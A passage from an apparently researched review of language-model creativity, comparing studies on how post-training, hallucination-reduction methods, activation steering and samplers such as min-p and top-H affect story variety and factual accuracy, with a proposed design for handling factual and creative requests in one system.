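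The second reply is stronger. Sui had a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score sentences written by four post-trained models and by the human authors. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories. A negative PMI gap means that the human sentences depended less on the story so far than the models' sentences did.

| Model that wrote the text | Ratio, scored by itself | Ratio, scored by Llama | PMI gap, scored by itself | PMI gap, scored by Llama |
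|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | −2.20 | −0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | −1.95 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | −1.87 | −0.62 |

Most of the difference in surprisal disappears. The PMI gap shrinks less, but still by at least two thirds. The remaining difference has the same direction for all four models and on the workshop stories, so human sentences probably are somewhat harder to predict from their context. Some of it could come from the scorer, since Llama may be better suited to predicting other models' prose than a human author's. Sui didn't rescore the base models, so this check doesn't show whether post-training widened the gap.

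### Fiction, news and the shape of a story

If the gap matters for literature in particular, it should be wider for fiction than for other writing. Sui tested eight post-trained models on essays, news reports and amateur stories from Reddit. The surprisal ratio for fiction (3.11) was about the same as for essays (3.07) and slightly lower than for news (3.31). The PMI gap was about a quarter wider for fiction, at −2.15 compared with −1.71 and −1.73 for the other two. But each model scored its own text, so the wider PMI gap may mean only that human fiction departs further from its context than news does, which makes it harder for a model to predict.

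Researchers can also look for flatness without token probabilities. For *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, *Tell-Me-A-Story* and StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. They measured how far the topic moves from each sentence to the next, then how uneven those moves are. For example, a story with moves of 1, 1, 1 and 5 stays on a subject and then jumps, while one with four moves of 2 covers the same distance at a steady pace.

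On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's moves were 8.0% less uneven than the human authors'. The difference grew to 15.1% after fine-tuning on examples and 22.2% by the end of post-training. Conflict, surprise and curiosity also became less common, and neutral sentences more common. The differences in style between the three sources shrank by over 90%, so the final model continued literary and amateur stories in much the same style.

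This is better evidence than Sui's ratio that post-training flattens individual stories, because no model scores its own probabilities. But it covers only one model family, and part of the first drop may come from the prompt, since the base model received only the story while the later versions were also told to continue it.

### Whether surprising text is better

Human text might be more surprising only because it is noisier. To check, Sui scored passages with a model trained on experts' preferences in creative writing and compared the scores with the uncertainty measures. More surprising continuations tended to score higher, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. For PMI, they were −0.11 and −0.08. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank. Sui calls the relationship strong in the conclusion but modest in the appendix,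 which is more accurate.

The relationship was weakest for human text from *The New Yorker*, the kind of writing that matters most to the literary argument. The average correlation between surprisal and quality there was 0.02, and it wasn't significant under any of the 28 models. Sui suggests that professional stories are already near the best level of uncertainty, so a little more or less makes no difference. That could be right, but the scorer may also be bad at ranking stories that have all passed a demanding editor.

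Sui also looked for a level of surprisal beyond which quality falls. Most models showed such a peak for human text from the workshop stories, but none did for the other two collections. Even where a peak appeared, it explained less than 1% of additional variation, which is too little to set a target for a decoder.

### Variety across samples

Karouzos and colleagues tested models on story prompts from Reddit, among other tasks. Sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the fully trained Think and Instruct models. Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 with training, but the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases could therefore conclude that training had made the stories more varied.

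A language model nevertheless judged the narrower models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half the time against it. Some of the base model's variety may have come from stories that ignored the prompt or were incoherent, which readers would not miss. The researchers separated errors from real variety on tasks with checkable answers, but nobody has an equivalent check for stories. The judge was also a post-trained model and may have favoured a familiar style.

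In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with post-trained versions, which researchers often call aligned models. For the writing test, three versions with 70 billion parameters wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Human judges compared pairs of poems in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest covered one topic and used five poems from each version.

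| Version that wrote the winning poem | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3, another post-trained version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won every contest for originality. But originality barely correlated with which poems people preferred (−0.08 on average, compared with 0.34 for pleasantness). If annotators for preference data judge poems in the same way, training on their choices rewards originality very little. The sample is small, with sixty poems on four topics, and each contest identifies only the best poem, so these results are weak evidence about a typical one.

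The same researchers asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, but the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of rounds and Meta's version won 31.0%.

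These results show that surprise within a text doesn't measure variety across samples. A model can vary its wording from token to token and still return to the same number or plot in each sample. Meta's post-training made Llama 3.1's prose slightly more surprising in Sui's data, but post-trained Llama 3.1 was far more predictable from one sample to the next in West and Potts's tests.

### A study that found no difference

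In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) compared the variety of stories written by models and by humans. They took 500 Reddit story prompts, each with ten human stories, and had four models write ten stories per prompt under each of five decoding settings. For each set of ten stories, they calculated how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and plotted the three numbers as a point in space. They call the outline of the 500 points a credal set, and their calibration score measures how well a model's outline matches the human one.

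No model came close to a score of 1, which would be a full match. The base model Gemma-2B scored highest, with 0.434 at temperature 0.7. Base models averaged 0.274 and instruction-tuned models 0.305, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.486).

This is weak evidence that post-training leaves variety unchanged. The base models were GPT2-XL and Gemma-2B, and the instruction-tuned ones were Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The groups also differ in model family, size and age, and these differences could hide any effect of post-training. With only two models in each group, the test could also have missed a sizeable difference.

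The instruction-tuned models' outlines were 3.5 times as large, and larger than the human one. The size of an outline measures how much variety changes between prompts, so a larger outline does not show more creative variety. A model that wrote ten very different stories for every prompt would have a small outline, while one that wrote near-identical stories for some prompts and very different ones for others would have a large outline.

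More variety isn't always closer to human writing, a point this study raises and the others mostly leave aside. Some prompts led people to write similar stories, and a model that matched human variety well would vary less on those. Gemma-2B scored 0.434 at temperature 0.7 but only 0.212 at 1.2.

### Sameness across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much switching models would help a writer who finds one model repetitive. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, sampled 50 replies to each, and measured the cosine similarity between the replies' embeddings.

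Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case. Mixing models may add less variety than one would expect if many people rely on them for ideas.

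As a reference point for the similarity figures, Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible replies to the same prompt will share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary. They measured pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8.

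Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline. The problem persists in newer models, since Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within the 15 models they tested.

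Counting ideas shows variety more clearly than similarity scores do. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compared time to. In their own sample, 80.5% of replies mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In replies from 43 of the models Jiang and colleagues studied, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% a weaver. So the models did concentrate heavily on one idea, but they also produced many rarer ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so these results exaggerate how concentrated replies are in general.

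Developers may be able to bring out the rarer ideas by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models for startling imagery or told them to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

Neither study compared these models with their base versions, so the sameness may come from shared pretraining data as much as from post-training. Reward models could contribute to it. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models agreed less well with people when replies were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good stories higher, training on those scores will make the language model favor that story. Treating such uncertain scores as ties might preserve some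 variety, contrary to the argument that using uncertainty estimates limits creativity.

Nobody yet knows how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many people might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing site, but discarded them as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

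## Testing whether fewer factual errors mean less creativity

Sui's figures and the other measurements of variety describe finished text. They can show that more accurate models write less varied stories, but not that the accuracy causes the loss of variety, because something else may change both.

Early arguments that mistakes help creativity relied heavily on analogy. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, point out that astronomers first dismissed Copernicus's sun-centred system as an error. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, tested the link experimentally. They gave Llama models questions with at least three correct answers, sampled 50 replies to each, and counted the wrong replies and the distinct correct answers. When they raised the temperature of Llama-3-8B from 0.6 to 1.0, both numbers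 rose. They conclude that creativity always comes with factual errors.

A toy language model shows why fewer factual errors don't necessarily mean less creativity. Suppose that when asked to name a desert animal at temperature 1, it answers camel (probability 0.6), scorpion (0.2), fennec fox (0.1) or, wrongly, penguin (0.1).

| Setting | Wrong answers | Different right animals in ten samples, on average |
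|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.4% | 1.8 |
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Temperature 1, penguin removed | 0% | 2.6 |

Errors and variety both rise with temperature, but the variety doesn't depend on the errors. Removing the penguin gets rid of every error and slightly increases variety.

Other data suggest the opposite. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each reply for both imagination and unsupported content. Of the 23 correlations that passed the paper's statistical checks, 22 were negative, so more imaginative models tended to produce less unsupported content. But 17 of the 23 used versions of the imagination score that deduct credit for unsupported content, which builds in some of the negative relationship. The overall correlation also shrank from −0.41 to −0.09 after controlling for a rough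 measure of general ability, perhaps because more capable models are both more imaginative and less likely to produce unsupported content.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to change something inside a model or its procedure, hold the rest fixed, and measure both errors and creativity. If both fall, the change caused both declines, but other ways of reducing errors may not have the same effect.

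### Three ways to reduce errors

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) used creative tasks to test three existing methods for reducing factual errors. They expected all three to make models less creative.

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. For example, a model listing politicians born in New York may include Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago and can remove the name. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on biographies. The share of facts that a checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Supported facts therefore fell only from roughly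 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5, so most of the lost facts were unsupported. However, without outside information, a model may confirm its own mistake, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how the model picks each token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from evidence that factual knowledge enters the predictions mainly in a model's later layers. They read a prediction from an earlier layer as well as the final one, and score each token by how much its probability has grown:

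$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

Suppose a model is naming the capital of Washington state. The early layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.40. Ordinary decoding favours Seattle. DoLa compares the ratios of final to early probability, which are 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia. If these are the only two candidates, it gives Olympia, the right answer, a probability of 89%. Ratios between tiny probabilities are unreliable, so DoLa first discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

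Retrieval-augmented generation, the third method, searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues used the top three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and programming solutions. They applied retrieval only to programming, because story writing has no obvious collection to search.

### What the creativity scores measure

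The programming test, NeoCoder, comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. It has 199 competition problems, each with about 30 human solutions. The test bans one more technique at each round, such as loops and then recursion, to push the model towards unusual solutions. It produces two scores:

- **Convergent creativity** is the share of solutions that pass the software tests and avoid the banned techniques.
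- **Divergent creativity** is the average share of a solution's techniques that none of the human solutions used. A program with four techniques, one of them new, scores 0.25.

A program can score well on divergent creativity without working. The benchmark's developers give an example in which GPT-4's solution is novel but wrong.

For stories, Banerjee and colleagues used CS4, a test by Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *CS4*. GPT-4 writes a base story, and the tested model revises it to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. The convergent score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of requirements met. The divergent score measures how rarely word sequences repeat:

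$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words}}$$

"The cat sat and the cat slept" has six two-word sequences, five of them distinct. None of its longer sequences repeat, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. A string of random words would score close to 1. The score also measures only repetition within one story, not variety across samples.

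Other automatic measures have similar problems. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a score based on how much of a text's wording already appears on the web. The score separated human plots from model-written ones (0.72 against 0.53), but barely separated unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones (0.76 against 0.75). A model used as a judge gave consistent ratings across three runs only 40% of the time.

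### Opposite effects from different methods

The table shows approximate changes in divergent creativity for four of the five models, compared with ordinary generation. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints. The changes are relative, so a 10% increase would raise a score from 0.20 to 0.22.

| Model | Self-checking, code | DoLa, code | Retrieval, code | Self-checking, stories | DoLa, stories |
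|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5 to −1% | −3 to +1.5% | +5 to +8% | down to −8% |
| Llama 8B | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | down to −5% | +5 to +8% | −3 to −2% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | −0.5 to +1.5% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2% | −2.5 to +3% | −2.5 to +2.5% | about +2% | −3 to −2% |

Self-checking raised the score in most models, and DoLa mostly lowered it. Convergent creativity barely changed under any method. Banerjee and colleagues describe retrieval as having no effect, although it lowered Llama 8B's score by up to 5%, more than DoLa lowered any model's score on code. If that drop counts as no effect, DoLa's effect on code is also too small to count. The evidence for DoLa's effect on stories is somewhat stronger, because all three models' scores changed in the same direction.

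Banerjee and colleagues suggest that self-checking helped because the questions make the model explore more alternatives, but they didn't test this. The revision alone might be responsible, since a second draft gives the model another chance to change its wording or approach. Having the model revise without any questions would separate the two explanations.

The researchers suspect that DoLa subtracts the layers that support creativity. They trained probes to predict whether a solution would be divergently creative, and the early layers predicted it best. When they amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive ones, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder without a loss of convergent creativity. But DoLa also discards unlikely tokens, while the ordinary runs sampled from the whole vocabulary. This cutoff alone could reduce variety, and running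 it without the layer contrast would measure its effect.

The retrieval result is weak evidence about the effects of good retrieval. The programming problems were embedded in short narratives, while the documents were mostly technical, so the search may have found little useful material.

More importantly, Banerjee and colleagues didn't report how many factual errors the models made in these runs, so the experiment shows only how methods that reduce errors elsewhere affect two creativity scores. It is decent evidence that such methods don't necessarily make a model less creative, but weak evidence about the size of any trade-off.

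### Switching off parts that matter for stories

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, measured both sides. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for parts of each model that contribute to creative writing. The candidates were attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and quarters of MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. The search went as follows:

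1. Replace one component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This is called mean ablation. The component still makes its usual contribution but no longer responds to the particular text.
2. Have the altered model write stories for two tests, and record how far its creativity scores fall.
3. Repeat for every component, combine the rankings from the two tests, and keep the ten components with the largest falls.
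4. Ablate each of the ten again, one at a time, while the model answers factual questions.

One of the story tests was CS4, judged by GPT-4. The other came from *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024). The model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and must use them in a story of up to five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, is the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. Glazer and colleagues cite evidence that this score agrees well with experts' judgments, but a story that changes subject for no reason would also score well.

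When Glazer and colleagues switched off some of these components, accuracy rose on 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests. For example, Qwen's answer for the host of the 2006 World Cup changed from Italy to Germany, which is correct. As a control, they also switched off 200 randomly chosen components. Switching off several of the ten story components raised accuracy well beyond the range seen with the random ones. The altered models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, and their answers were about as long, so general damage or shorter answers probably don't explain the gains.

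However, the accuracy measure can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was founded, Qwen first answered "1645" and then, after an ablation, "1640s". The test counts this as a corrected error, although the first answer gave the right year. Some of the gain may therefore come from following the expected format. Grading the answers by meaning would show how much.

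Only the components that stood out from the control appear in the main results. Switching off the others in the top ten also made stories less creative, but without a clear gain in accuracy, so the two abilities overlap only partly. It would also help to know how switching off the best of the 200 random components affects stories. If switching one off raises accuracy without making stories less creative, a developer could reduce errors that way.

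### Steering in both directions

Glazer and colleagues also changed the models' activations directly. For 50 sets of three words, each model wrote one story from a prompt that asked for an unconventional plot and one from a prompt that asked for a straightforward one. The average difference between the activations gave a creativity direction, $v$. During generation they added a multiple of it at every token:

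$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards creative writing and a negative one pushes it away. These are some of the results, with accuracy measured on trivia questions:

| $\alpha$ | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
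| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

I would expect any strong push to hurt accuracy; here a push away from creativity improved it, which general damage can't explain.

Even along this direction, though, more errors don't reliably bring more creativity. At $\alpha = 2$, Qwen's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points while the surprise of its stories rose by 5%. At $\alpha = 1$, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but its stories became no more surprising.

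Steering along this direction also affected tasks other than story writing. When Glazer and colleagues asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, steering towards creativity raised Llama's score from 19.3 to 28.6. Steering away from creativity lowered both models' scores on this task and on one where they had to come up with unrelated words.

### What the cosine similarities show

To compare creativity with error, Glazer and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between activations for wrong and right trivia answers. The cosine similarity of two directions is

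$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The creativity and error directions had a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42 and 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so these similarities are far higher than chance would produce.

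However, meaningful directions can overlap for many reasons. As a control, Glazer and colleagues used the direction from negative to positive film reviews. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen, so in Qwen a supposedly unrelated property had a fairly strong negative overlap with creativity.

Cosine similarity also doesn't show what two directions have in common. Models tend to get questions about obscure subjects wrong, and the creative prompts asked for unusual plots. Both directions might partly represent unfamiliar material, in which case they could be similar without creativity and error causing each other. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing right and wrong answers to equally obscure questions.

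One step along Qwen's creativity direction moves the activations 0.74 of a step along the error direction and 0.67 of a step at right angles to it. A researcher could also test steering with only the part at right angles. If stories became more surprising while factual accuracy held steady, creativity and factual error would be separable in practice.

### Whether the trade-off is structural

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into how these models represent and generate text. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation, since the same interventions changed both outcomes in two models from different developers. But it supports a narrower claim, that some of the mechanisms these models use to write surprising stories also make them worse at answering short factual questions.

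Calling the trade-off "structural" suggests that it is harder to avoid than these results show. Both models are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may be able to separate creativity from factual recall. The steering results rely on semantic surprise to measure creativity in stories. The interventions were also crude, because they applied the same change whatever the user had asked for. A model could use the same component for both tasks and still adjust its behaviour to the request. Glazer and colleagues themselves suggest that developers might separate creative and factual modes through training or context.

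The self-checking result fits this narrower reading. Chain-of-Verification lets the model write freely and then checks the claims, without suppressing any component, so it can remove a false birthplace without making the next story more predictable. It reduced errors in its original tests and mostly raised divergent creativity in tests by Banerjee and colleagues. Nobody has shown both effects in the same run, and the two creativity studies used different scores, so this is a plausible but undemonstrated counterexample to the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable.

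### An experiment with an uncertainty threshold

Neither study tests an uncertainty threshold, which would block a reply when its uncertainty estimate is too high. Self-checking, DoLa, retrieval, ablation and steering all change what a model writes instead, so the results don't show how such a filter would affect stories.

A direct test would keep the model, prompts and temperature fixed and change only the filter:

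1. Choose an estimate that scores individual replies, such as average surprisal per token. On labelled factual questions, find the cutoff that brings the error rate among the remaining answers down to, say, 5%.
2. Apply that cutoff to new factual questions and to story requests. Whenever it blocks a reply, draw another, up to ten times.
3. Run the same requests with no filter, and again with a filter that blocks the same share of replies at random.
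4. Measure the error rate on the factual questions. For the stories, have readers who don't know which filter was in use rate quality and originality, and count the different plots for each prompt.
5. Repeat with stricter and looser cutoffs, and with several models.

The random filter separates the effect of blocking stories from the effect of choosing which ones to block. If readers rate 20% of unfiltered stories as highly original, random blocking should leave that share at about 20%. If the share falls to 8% under the uncertainty filter, the filter is removing original stories disproportionately. If it stays near 20% while factual errors fall, that uncertainty estimate and cutoff reduce errors without a measurable loss of originality. The researchers should also record how often all ten attempts fail, because getting no story is worse for the user than getting less varied stories.

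Semantic entropy would be a poor estimate to use here because a cutoff that blocks doubtful factual answers would also block any set of ten different stories.

This experiment would test only filters. To test a training method such as RLCR, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with the confidence reward and one without, and compare their stories as well as their factual errors.

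## Setting up one system for factual and creative work

One model can handle both kinds of work if the operator applies each uncertainty estimate only where it fits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the kind of request. Check whether it lacks a necessary detail, whether it has one right answer, several or none, and whether any part of an open-ended reply has to be true.
2. Choose an estimate and an action that suit that kind.
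3. Choose how to sample.
4. Test reliability and variety separately.

A safety check runs on every request, whatever its kind.

An uncertainty score can't distinguish between these kinds of request, so the system needs a separate router for the first step, such as a small classifier or a short prompt to a model. *Why Don't You Know?* argues that future estimates should report why a model is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. Its experiments cover only question answering, so builders have to test whether the same approach works for routing stories.

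### Three requests

| Request | Kind | Estimate | Action | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the highest safe daily dose of ibuprofen for a healthy adult? | One right answer, costly errors | Calibrated chance that the answer is right | Look it up, then answer or abstain | Most probable tokens |
| How long is the flight to Birmingham? | Missing details | Probe or prompt that detects missing information | Ask the user | Not needed yet |
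| Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper | No single right answer | None for correctness | Write several drafts | Wide, with a limit on unlikely tokens |

For the dose, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 99 and a referral to a pharmacist lose 1. The formula then gives a threshold of 98/100, or 0.98. Few estimates are reliable at that level, and an engineer checking one needs 149 labelled answers without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. It is safer to have the system retrieve the dose from a drug reference and abstain if it isn't listed there.

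The flight question doesn't include a starting point, and there are Birminghams in England and Alabama. Ten sampled answers might still all be "about an hour and a quarter", which gives a semantic entropy of zero. The system should therefore check for missing details before it uses any uncertainty score, and ask which Birmingham the user means and where they are flying from.

For the story, the operator switches off any filter based on semantic entropy.

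Each type of request also needs its own test. For questions about doses, the builder measures the error rate among the answers shown to users and the share of questions the system declines. For unclear questions, the builder counts both missed and needless requests for clarification. For stories, readers rate the drafts, and the builder counts the different plots among the drafts they find acceptable. If a change halved factual errors but also halved the number of plots, a single average over these tests could hide the loss.

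### A historical novel with correct dates

Some requests belong to two kinds at once. Suppose a novelist wants a scene set before the Battle of Waterloo, with invented characters but correct dates, and the model writes:

> On 16 June 1815, Captain Harrow slipped away from the Duchess of Richmond's ball with a letter in his boot. Two days later he stood in the mud at Waterloo.

An average surprisal score for this passage would count the captain and his letter against it as well as the date. The system can instead use a form of Chain-of-Verification that checks only the historical claims:

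1. The model writes the scene with the creative settings.
2. A second call lists the claims that the user wants to be true, which here means the dates.
3. The system turns each claim into a question that makes sense on its own, such as "On what date did the Duchess of Richmond hold her ball in Brussels in 1815?", and looks up the answer.
4. The model changes only the sentences that contain an error, and the system checks the dates again.

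| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Harrow attended the ball | Invented | Leave alone |
| He hid a letter in his boot | Invented | Leave alone |
| The ball took place on 16 June | Historical | Change to 15 June |
| The battle came two days after the ball | Historical | Change to three days after |

The second round of checks is needed because of the last claim. "Two days later" was consistent with the original, wrong date for the ball. It became an error when the model corrected that date to 15 June, because the battle took place on 18 June.

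Each question in step 3 has one right answer, so estimates such as semantic entropy work well again. If no reference source covers the date, the system can sample several answers and flag the claim if they differ in meaning. The system should ask these questions in a fresh conversation with ordinary factual settings. Creativity and factual error share some mechanisms in small models, so a prompt that asks for original writing may make the checks less accurate.

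The second step is probably the weakest. The system never checks a claim that is missing from the list, and it may mistake a deliberate change for an error. Novelists sometimes move dates on purpose, so a good system would show the user its corrections.

### Min-p and top-H

In the third step, the operator chooses a sampling method. Two methods use the model's uncertainty at each token to decide how many candidates to allow, so that high temperatures don't produce nonsense.

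Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, often 0.1, of the most likely token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to get creative text that stays coherent. Baker had the idea and first shared it with hobbyists who run open models.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, object that min-p looks only at the top token, so it applies the same cutoff whether the rest of the probability sits on a few good candidates or on hundreds of poor ones. Top-H uses the entropy of the whole distribution. It adds tokens from the most probable down and stops before the entropy of the kept tokens, $q$, exceeds a fixed share of the original entropy:

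$$H(q) \le 0.4\,H(p)$$

Here are eight invented candidates for the next word after "The keeper opened the door and found a":

| Next word | Original probability | After min-p | After top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| stranger | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| child | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| lantern | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| body | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| gull | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| staircase | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
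| piano | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Min-p sets its cutoff at 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, and removes only "piano". The original entropy is 1.86 nats, so top-H sets its limit at 0.74. "Letter" and "stranger" together have an entropy of 0.67, which is within the limit. Adding "child" would raise it to 1.06, so top-H keeps only the first two words.

At temperature 2, the probabilities move closer together, so min-p keeps all eight words, while top-H still keeps two. This restriction keeps top-H text coherent at high temperatures, but it can also leave few tokens to choose from. In a test by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues at temperature 1.5, top-H kept 3.5 tokens on average.

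### The evidence for these samplers

The abstract of *Top-H Decoding* reports a gain over min-p of up to 25.63% "on creative writing benchmarks", but that number comes from the mathematics test GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.35% on it with top-H and 13.72% with min-p, both at temperature 2. The same model scored 76.35% with top-H at temperature 1, so temperature 2 would be the wrong setting for anyone who wanted correct answers.

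Top-H's largest gain on Alpaca-Eval, a set of general instructions that the paper treats as creative writing, was 17.11 percentage points. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered its win rate on Alpaca-Eval by 3.78 points, compared with 34.06 points for top-p.

GPT-4o also rated stories written from three prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, top-H stories averaged 7.65 to 8.85 out of 10 and min-p stories 6.65 to 7.85. The researchers chose the value 0.4 using the same judging prompt, which may have favoured their method. When 14 doctoral students rated stories, top-H's lead over min-p was only 0.14 to 0.50 points, smaller than the reported margins of error. None of these tests measured how many different plots each sampler produced, so they are evidence about single texts, not variety across samples.

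The evidence for min-p has drawn detailed criticism. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, went back to the original data and found several problems:

- The human study had also collected scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total, but the paper left them out. Its authors added them after the critics pointed this out.
- Of 12 comparisons between min-p and the other samplers, only one was significant after correction for the number of tests.
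- More participants said they preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.
- In the tests with a model as judge, min-p got about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling.

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a large test on GSM8K, trying the same number of settings for each sampler to find its best ones. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other samplers. They accept that it may help somewhat at high temperatures, but quality was lower there than at ordinary temperatures.

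The same objection applies to top-H, because it was tested against min-p and top-p at one fixed setting each. Until someone tunes all the samplers equally, an operator has little reason to expect much from switching. A sensible first experiment is to try a few temperatures with the existing sampler and have readers compare the stories.

Adaptive Contrastive Search (Garces Arias et al., 2024) is an earlier method of this kind. It uses the model's uncertainty at each step to set how strongly it penalises tokens that would make the text repetitive. Sui cites it as a sign that uncertainty-based methods can balance coherence and variety.

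### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A sampler can vary the wording and still leave the model telling the same story. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame this partly on the people who rate replies. Readers tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a reward model learns to score typical text higher:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + w \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

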